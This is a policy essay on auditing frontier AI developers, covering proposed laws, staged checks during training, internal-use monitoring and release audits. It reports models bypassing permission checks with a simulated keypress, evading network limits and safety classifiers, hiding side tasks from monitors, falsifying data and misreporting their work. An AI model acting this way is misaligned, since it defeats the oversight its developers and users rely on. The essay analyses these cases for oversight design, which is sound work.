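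The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further by requiring signatories to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and normally to have independent evaluators test the model. Signatories can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

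### Audits by stage and audits by date

Illinois schedules its audits only by date, so a developer could train several models, use them internally and release them between two audits. The state also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but the developer writes this report and no auditor has to see it first. Neither of California's two laws requires an audit.

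The FRONTIER Act would schedule audits every year and reports every six months. The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information, new capabilities or a change to a model had undermined its earlier findings. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a substantial modification, or to check whether the developer had carried out corrective actions.

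These events do not include the start of a training run, the first internal use of a model or a release in itself. If the IVO saw no reason to revise its earlier findings, a new model could reach the public without a fresh assessment. In this industry, six months is also long enough to miss a release like Astra's.

The EU Code is closer to a staged audit, because it requires a full risk assessment before release. Signatories also run lighter tests at "trigger points" earlier in development, such as after a certain amount of training. But they choose the trigger points and generally run these tests themselves, so this is mostly staged self-assessment with an outside check near the end.

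### Powers to stop a model

At Hinkley Point, the builder had to persuade ONR before going past a hold point. Most AI rules instead let development continue unless the government can justify stopping it.

From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and any developer that files it and pays can carry on, so the requirement is not a hold point. The Act gives Illinois officials no specific power to block a dangerous model.

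The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of every size. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The timetable for these orders is tight. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It takes effect at once and lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on 10 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making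 a new finding on the current facts. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the same section, no federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could challenge any attempt to do so in court. The section suits a sudden emergency better than the more likely case in which auditors find weak security or poor testing but cannot show that disaster is near. In that case, the government would have to rely on fines and court injunctions, which would enforce the developer's duties to report and cooperate more directly than any duty to make the model safe.

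In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the AI Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not need to show that a catastrophe is imminent. But these powers apply only to models that developers place on the European market, and a recall does little once people have downloaded the weights.

### Private verifiers or government examiners

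The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one set of national rules for overseeing the few companies that build the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Licensed verifiers fit this aim because they can change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its regulations. Licence applicants would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them current, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than a government department can.

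Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers can help developers but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances for a national security review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November 2026 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether the model has dangerous cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

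This is the nearest thing to a hold point in the recent bills, but the developer can go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That exception protects companies from an agency that never answers, but a shortage of NSA staff could reduce the review to a short delay. The review also comes late and mainly covers what the model can do, so it would not replace an audit of the developer's security or management.

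Others would go further. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do, and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework, not yet a bill. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring.

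The case for government examiners is strongest for tests that involve secret knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Stein and colleagues' analysis also suggests this. For checks on governance and ordinary security, private auditors seem adequate if somebody independent reviews their work. Combining the two would require both a licensing office and a team of government scientists, and would cost more than either approach alone.

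### Paying auditors and finding enough of them

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have almost the same independence rules for the yearly auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year, and neither text requires developers to change auditors after a set period. California adds a cooling-off rule that bars an auditor from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

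The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

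The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than an auditor's opinion of a safety framework. Even so, the experiment supports a change that would be simple to make. Illinois will already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with a pool of firms appointed according to their expertise and funded by both public money and industry fees.

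The FRONTIER Act relies more on the licence. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses, though it may also encourage it to make long lists of recommendations just to protect its licence.

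In return, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only person able to punish a careless IVO.

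Accountants have criticised the bill, drawing on their own profession's experience. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless verification is truly independent and records are made as events happen. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. It contains no general duty for developers to log decisions as they make them, although auditors depend on such logs.

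A shortage of auditors could weaken all these schemes. The people best able to audit a frontier developer often work for one, or did until recently, so strict independence rules reduce an already small supply. Legislators seem to have expected a shortage, since the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, and would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent.

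The duty to hire an IVO would begin only once the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take on a client, and existing very large developers would then have a year to comply. Since the licensing rules could take 180 days, the first assessments might begin 18 months or more after the bill became law. No assessments would begin if no suitable firm applied for a license.

### Whether to require audits yet

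Opponents of mandatory audits have influence in Washington. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, MeriTalk reported. The administration also strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues.

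One argument against a mandate is that it is premature. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have had little time to agree on any for catastrophic AI risk. Brundage and colleagues note that current audits still rely largely on trusting what the company says. A mandate could therefore produce reports that reassure the public more than they should. But auditors learn by auditing, and Stein and colleagues advise governments to build their expertise that way. A law that started with modest compliance audits and required auditors to state how much assurance their conclusions provide would be easier to defend than one that promised proof of safety.

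Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. A permanent team of 50 specialists, at a generous $1 million each a year, would cost $150 million over three years. That is 1.5% of the $10 billion a company must spend on AI in the same period to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. It would be 15% for a company at the $1 billion threshold, which is a good reason to ask less of smaller developers, as the bill does. Delay could cost much more than auditors' fees, especially if several governments asked for separate audits. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent requirements, and California must allow IVOs to reuse similar earlier work.

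A more serious objection is the risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine. A developer that is one of only four or five possible clients has great power over a small auditing firm. But voluntary audits have the same weakness, and developers can also end them whenever they like. The risk of capture is mainly a reason not to let developers choose their auditors, and a much weaker reason not to require audits.

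Illinois developers will not face their first compulsory audit until 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that they consider a trial audit before then, which would also give the auditors practice.

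## Auditing before and during training

None of the laws and bills described above requires an audit before a large training run starts. An auditor at that stage would have no model to test, but the developer would already have made many of the decisions that determine how risky the run will be.

### What an auditor can examine before the run

The auditor needs to start with the developer's framework, because it supplies the standard for judging everything else. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) normally requires a signatory's framework to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would need. An auditor can check much of this by reading the framework. A threshold such as "meaningful help to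 a novice" in making a weapon can't be measured until the developer names a test and a passing score.

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence auditors would need in each phase of development and pair each item with a test. In one, the auditor compares past deployment decisions with the numerical limits in the company's statement of acceptable risk, looking for breaches and exceptions. In another, the auditor reads the unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee to see whether any deployment went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. Both tests use past decisions, so an auditor can carry them out before a new training run begins, but will learn little from them about a developer that has not yet had to make a difficult decision.

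The list has no entry for the training plan or the compute budget, but Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see training processes and the allocation of computing power. The plan gives the auditor a baseline. If a developer planned 10²⁷ operations and its records later show 1.5 × 10²⁷, the developer has to explain the difference. Finding a run that the developer left out of its plans is much harder. The budget also shows whether the developer has set aside chips and staff for the safety tests it has promised.

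EU signatories already give the AI Office a rough plan of this kind. Their report on each model must outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. But the report is due before the current model goes on the market, whatever stage the next one has reached, so a regulator that wanted to examine plans before training would need a separate filing.

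The data plan covers sources, filters and synthetic data. To test the filters, an auditor could plant 1,000 marked documents about dangerous viruses in a copy of the data and count how many the filters catch. If they caught 970 and the full dataset held 200,000 such documents, about 6,000 would remain after filtering at that rate. The plan should also name the models that will write any synthetic data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model working inside a company could poison the training data of its successors.

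The Code requires developers to state which kinds of attacker their security is meant to keep out, and lets them strengthen it in stages as a model becomes more capable. Staging makes sense for early checkpoints, which may be no more capable than models anyone can download. But a training run can be shorter than the time needed to install new controls. If the controls take 150 days to install and the run lasts 100, the developer has to start installing them at least 50 days before training begins to have them ready when it ends.

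Finally, the auditor needs to know what would make a company stop developing a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists conditions for halting development separately from conditions for halting deployment. A company can continue to train and use a model without releasing it, so a promise about release is not enough. The Code's commitment on acceptable risk covers both development and deployment.

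ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for American federal law, would require every framework to include conditions for stopping development. It also suggests halting work while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. Such a halt would give a regulator great power over a developer in the middle of an expensive training run, and would probably need a deadline for settling the dispute.

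Before a training run begins, an auditor can rehearse stopping it by giving the manager on duty an unannounced mock test result above the threshold and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop training. The written conditions for stopping are of very little use if nobody on the night shift knows who has that authority.

### A training plan is not a drawing

A training plan specifies the data, computing power and method, but the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. An auditor reviewing the plan can therefore conclude that the developer is ready for a model that reaches a certain risk tier, but not that the model will stay below that tier.

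Forecasts reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Developers can extrapolate from small training runs to estimate how accurately a larger model will predict text. Text prediction improves fairly smoothly with computing power, but it is a poor guide to when a model will learn a particular skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Post-training then adds abilities that a forecast for the base model doesn't cover.

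The Code requires developers to estimate when they will first have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. An auditor can compare these estimates with later results, so there would at least be a record if a developer's estimates were repeatedly wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 and released only to a few partners, is a recent example of a surprise. Anthropic reported that the model improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, and described a "striking leap" in its cyber abilities. The company noticed rapid progress during training and added a new safety check before staff could use the model widely. It also called its method for detecting acceleration in performance trends very noisy and backward-looking.

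Forecasts of this quality can help a developer decide which safeguards to prepare, but they don't justify skipping later tests. A developer that forecasts a 20% chance of crossing the next tier should have that tier's safeguards ready, because one in five such runs would need them. The Code similarly requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after a test and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

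### Testing checkpoints and reading the logs

Once training begins, the auditor can test checkpoints. Anthropic ran automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score on each test. Slower tests, including a trial in which people with biology PhDs used the model, were run on an earlier snapshot from which the company had removed the safeguards. Anthropic used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the relevant ways.

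This is a reasonable way to fit long trials into a short schedule, but an auditor should check the comparison. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the company's objectively scored tests. If two snapshots both score that high, the auditor can't tell from their scores which is more capable, and would need to use harder tests or repeat part of the slow trial on the later snapshot.

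The auditor must also make sure it is testing the right file. Gomez and colleagues propose cryptographically comparing the version that passed its safety tests with the version in use. The developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, and any later change to the file would change the fingerprint. The auditor also checks the history of the training code for unauthorised or undocumented changes.

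Auditors can test a model without taking away a copy of its weights. Under the access scheme Gomez and colleagues describe, general auditors read policies and minutes through the company's ordinary systems. Technical auditors examine weights and sensitive test results in a "clean room", a computing environment with no outside connection and no way to export data.

Training logs can reveal behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and received rewards. An older Claude model summarised the transcripts and rated how concerning each one was, and researchers read some of the results. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would make its task easier in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

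These percentages are small, but a run of ten million episodes would include about 1,000 successes. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs in 0.01% of transcripts, an auditor would have to read a random sample of about 30,000. Nobody can read that many closely, so auditors will need AI tools as well. They can check a developer's tool by slipping in transcripts they know are bad and counting how many it flags.

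The developer should record the time of each decision during the training run, so that the auditor can check whether the test results were available beforehand. If a manager approved the next phase on Monday and the results arrived on Wednesday, the test did not influence the decision.

### Risks that arise before release

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During that time, a thief could copy the weights or an employee could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model with access to the company's systems could distort safety research or hide vulnerabilities in code.

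An audit at release would come too late to prevent any of this. By then, the model may also have written code or training data for its successor, and its influence could be hard to remove. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a company's own testing, with no customer involved. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems in released products, but internal use gets no such scrutiny.

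Anthropic's new safety check for Mythos Preview served as a hold point before wider internal use. For 24 hours, the company limited the model to a small group of testers and kept it out of the tools in which it could act as an agent. Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, which included replaying a week of real requests from the company's programmers and trying to persuade the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with the company's. However, it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it had not performed. Research leaders reviewed the results and allowed wider use.

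The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only later, by monitoring staff use of the model. In one case, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve that agent's permission requests without a human. Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare, so finding it required many transcripts, and the automated tester was poor at imitating very long tasks. A small group of testers also could not produce the variety of situations found in normal work, and the short deadline encouraged everyone to look for obvious faults.

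More time would have helped with some of these problems, but not with the lack of variety. The best solution is probably to widen access in steps and have auditors return after a few weeks of real use. Monitoring has to continue for later models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

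An auditor of internal use needs to know what the models do, who can use them and what happens when something goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues list information that developers should disclose on these points, some of which overlaps with the reports on internal use that several laws already require. The list includes how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details in confidence to regulators or other trusted outsiders.

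The share of changes that humans review doesn't show how carefully they review them. If agents propose 2,000 changes a day and ten people spend eight hours each reviewing them, every change can be reviewed, but the average review lasts less than two and a half minutes. ARI therefore proposes that developers report whether the volume and speed of AI output still allow a proper assessment. Developers would also have to report confidentially every quarter on how far AI had taken over their research, and again within four business days of a material change.

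The closest thing so far to an independent audit of internal use is a pilot METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the companies' internal use of AI as a whole and is not tied to any model release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but did not have the means to make it hard to stop.

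The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and each could redact its own confidential information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. A legal duty to take part would remove the option to leave, but would not by itself settle what the auditor may publish.

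A more demanding method is to attack the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read descriptions of the system would probably have missed them.

### Compute, capability or time

A regulator that wants checks during training must decide what triggers them. The Code lets developers define their trigger points by time, by training compute, by stage of development or in several other ways.

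Computing power is the easiest trigger to set in advance. The developer knows how fast its chips are working, so both sides can predict when a run will reach the threshold and schedule the audit. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year, so ARI would have the regulator regularly review the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

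A hold point based on measured capability is tied more closely to the danger. A rule might require training to stop when a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network without help. But someone must run the test to find out whether the model has reached that point, so the rule still needs a timetable for testing. The test may also understate the model's ability, and a developer that designs its own test has a reason not to make it too sensitive.

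Audits at fixed calendar intervals cover periods when computing power hardly changes, such as long stretches of fine-tuning. But the intervals don't adjust to the speed of the work, so a developer that doubles its number of chips will do twice as much training between audits.

Combining triggers avoids some of these weaknesses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy then required full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. This makes it a better guide to a model's ability but harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on the developer's estimate of how much its methods have improved.

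### A 100-day training run

The spacing of the checks matters as much as the trigger. A run that reaches 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at a constant rate would perform 10²⁵ operations a day. If the rule requires a first check at 10²⁶ operations and another at each doubling, the checks would fall on day 10, day 20 (2 × 10²⁶), day 40 (4 × 10²⁶) and day 80 (8 × 10²⁶). The next doubling would come on day 160, after the run has ended.

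The table compares this rule with two others that also start on day 10. It counts only checks during the run and treats the end of the run as the end of the last gap.

| Rule | Days of checks | Longest gap | Operations in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fourfold increase | 10, 40 | 60 days | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Each doubling | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 40 days | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Every ten days | 10, 20, 30 and so on to 90 | 10 days | 10²⁶ |

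A good argument for the doubling rule is that each improvement in a model tends to need a larger increase in computing power than the one before, so a doubling late in the run may add about as much general ability as an early one. If so, the four checks divide the model's progress fairly evenly. With checks every ten days instead, the total computing power used would have doubled since the previous check on day 20 but grown by only 12.5% on day 90.

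However, the danger also depends on how capable the model already is and how long a problem goes unnoticed. Under the doubling rule, the longest gap runs from day 40 to day 80, when the model is far more capable than at the start. If it acquires a dangerous skill on day 41, nobody checks for 39 days, and during that time a thief could copy the weights while they have only the security meant for a weaker model. With checks every ten days, the wait would be nine days. Skills that appear suddenly strengthen the case for checks at fixed intervals, because checks spaced evenly by average progress can still come long after an important skill appears.

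The doubling rule also works badly in post-training. After day 100, the developer could use another 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 60% of the original run, before the next check was due. A regulator using the rule would need a separate check at the start of post-training and more checks at fixed intervals afterwards.

Nine full examinations in 100 days would be impractical. In an illustrative audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days of work to audit a developer's tests for dangerous cyber abilities alone. Most checks can instead be automated tests that the developer runs every ten days, sending the results to the auditor. The auditor would examine the model, the security and the logs more thoroughly on days 40 and 80 and at the end of the run. An unexpected jump in a test score would bring the next thorough examination forward.

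### Pausing the run or testing a copy

Construction work stops at a hold point, but an AI developer can save a checkpoint and continue training while auditors test the copy. Suppose a training run uses 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so that one idle day costs $9.6 million. If each check takes two days, pausing for four checks delays the run by eight days and costs about $77 million, while pausing for nine delays it by 18 days and costs about $173 million. Testing a copy on 2,000 separate chips for two days costs $192,000 per check, plus the auditors' time. The developer could reduce the cost of a pause by giving the idle chips other work, although rearranging a large cluster for two days may not be worthwhile.

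If training continues during the tests, the results will be slightly out of date. The model will have had 20% more training two days after the check on day 10, but only 2.5% more two days after the check on day 80. If the model fails and the developer has to discard the extra training, the developer loses two days of computing, just as it would have by pausing. Pausing therefore never saves money, so the only reason to pause is that continuing could itself cause harm.

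Continuing a pre-training run while auditors work is usually unlikely to cause harm directly, because the model is learning to predict text and has no tools with which to act. The main danger is that someone will steal or misuse a more capable checkpoint, so the regulator can let the run continue but forbid staff to use or copy new checkpoints until the results arrive. During reinforcement learning, however, the model may be running programs and trying to reach other computers. If auditors find that it can escape its test environment, more training gives it more chances to do so. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 because of this kind of problem.

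Continuing also makes it harder to stop. Managers who have just spent another $19 million on a run may be reluctant to accept a bad result and may find reasons to ask for another test. A regulator can counter this with a deadline, for example by requiring training to pause automatically if the auditor has not cleared the checkpoint within five days. The developer then has a reason to answer questions quickly. The auditor needs a deadline too, because an understaffed auditor could otherwise stop a safe run by being late.

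## Auditing at release and after release

When training ends, the developer decides whether to release the model, and to whom. An auditor at this stage checks whether the model met the developer's own release conditions, whether the tests support the developer's conclusion about risk, and whether customers will get the same safeguards the testers examined.

A release condition, like a risk threshold in a framework, needs a named test and a pass mark, and the developer should set both before seeing the results.

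The auditor has to know what each test covers to judge whether the tests support the conclusion. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its staff had given to coding agents, and compared how Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would continue them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because customers' tasks differ from its staff's. An auditor should look for places where a developer has used a result about one kind of work to support a claim about another.

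The software around a model also affects its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games, Astra scored 99.9% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If testers look for dangerous abilities with weaker software than an attacker could build, they will underestimate the risk.

Safeguards can differ between products that use the same model. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause a conversation when Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor does not cover Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface for programmers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In a newer interface, the monitor can flag some requests but cannot link them or pause the work. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT would learn little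 about the safeguards in either interface.

### Who tests models before release

In 2026, outside organisations mostly test models for particular dangers, at the developer's invitation. The table lists some of the outside tests reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and the other testers listed are private organisations.

| Tester | Subject | Conditions or access | Result for Astra |
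|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks on targets outside the assigned task | Simulated networks | 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days with a near-final version, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| Irregular | Cyberattack skills | Isolated environments without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
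| SecureBio | Biological safeguards | A version with safeguards switched on | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Four security testing firms | Ways around the safeguards | A test interface showing which layer blocked a request | No bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

These testers saw more than an ordinary customer would, but each examined only part of the system. Apollo did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had so little time and because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting.

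The testers had no vote on the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on a confidential safeguards report that is more detailed than the system card. A release auditor would need to see that report, along with any objections staff raised to it.

Late changes to safeguards can also prevent auditors from properly testing the final version. In April 2026, AISI spent six hours attacking the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting the model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A proper release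 audit would require the developer to freeze the safeguards early enough for the tester who found a fault to repeat the attack.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to act without authorisation.

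In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

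OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a model that was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work, an ability customers pay for. This is good evidence that a release condition can hold under commercial pressure.

However, OpenAI set the condition, ran the tests and made the decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both are part of OpenAI.

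The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, shows why a written pass mark matters. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was also one reason GPT-6.1 was held back. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and GPT-6.2 may still have been much better at reporting than GPT-6.1. An auditor could find out by giving both models the same tests and applying September's pass mark to each.

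### Making release audits compulsory

Supporters of compulsory release audits do not want safety to depend on each company's standards. In a typical proposal, a public body sets a minimum standard for the largest developers. Before a release, the developer submits a safety case, and an independent auditor checks it against the standard. The regulator can block the release if the case is too weak, and the developer must report incidents after release. The developer would bear the burden of proof, which falls on the government under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

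The main argument for compulsion is that a company that holds back a doubtful model can lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have called for common standards partly for this reason, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. They leave open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

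Governments already intervene at release without such a system. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). With a published standard, developers would at least know in advance what they had to show.

OpenAI scheduled the releases of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. A 30-day review of each, as in the American AI Security Act, would have kept the reviewers busy almost continuously. The delay would also make customers wait longer for improvements. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

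Delay can even reduce safety if the new model is safer. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other outside material could hijack a model. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

Staged audits would reduce the delay because an auditor who has followed a model since training only has to examine what is new. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it, which would have been long enough for a 30-day review. The auditor would still have to test the customer safeguards at the end, since developers often finish them last. A regulator could also let the developer give a small group of customers early access while the audit continued.

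**False assurance.** The public may take an approval to mean that a model is safe, when it means only that auditors found no serious fault in a few weeks of testing. Apollo's caution about its own results suggests this danger is real. Stating the level of assurance would help, but many people will read only the word "approved". The regulator should probably avoid that word and publish a narrower statement, such as "no objection to release to vetted users".

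Without an audit, the public has to rely on the developer's assurance alone. Even a limited audit is an improvement, provided the developer does not cut back its own testing because someone else has checked.

Experts do not agree on how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulators who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Even a basic measure of capability is hard to agree on. OpenAI proposes basing its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

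Regulators could begin with compliance audits. A lenient framework is easy to follow, so they would also need some minimum requirements, for example that every universal jailbreak testers have found for a dangerous subject has been fixed. They could review these requirements on set dates and relax any that had proved useless. None of this would settle how much risk the public should accept, which is a political question that auditors have no special authority to answer.

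### Configuration drift

An approval applies to a system as it was on a particular day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. One cause is configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but the prompts, filters, tools or routing software around it change. Routing software decides which model or safeguard handles a request.

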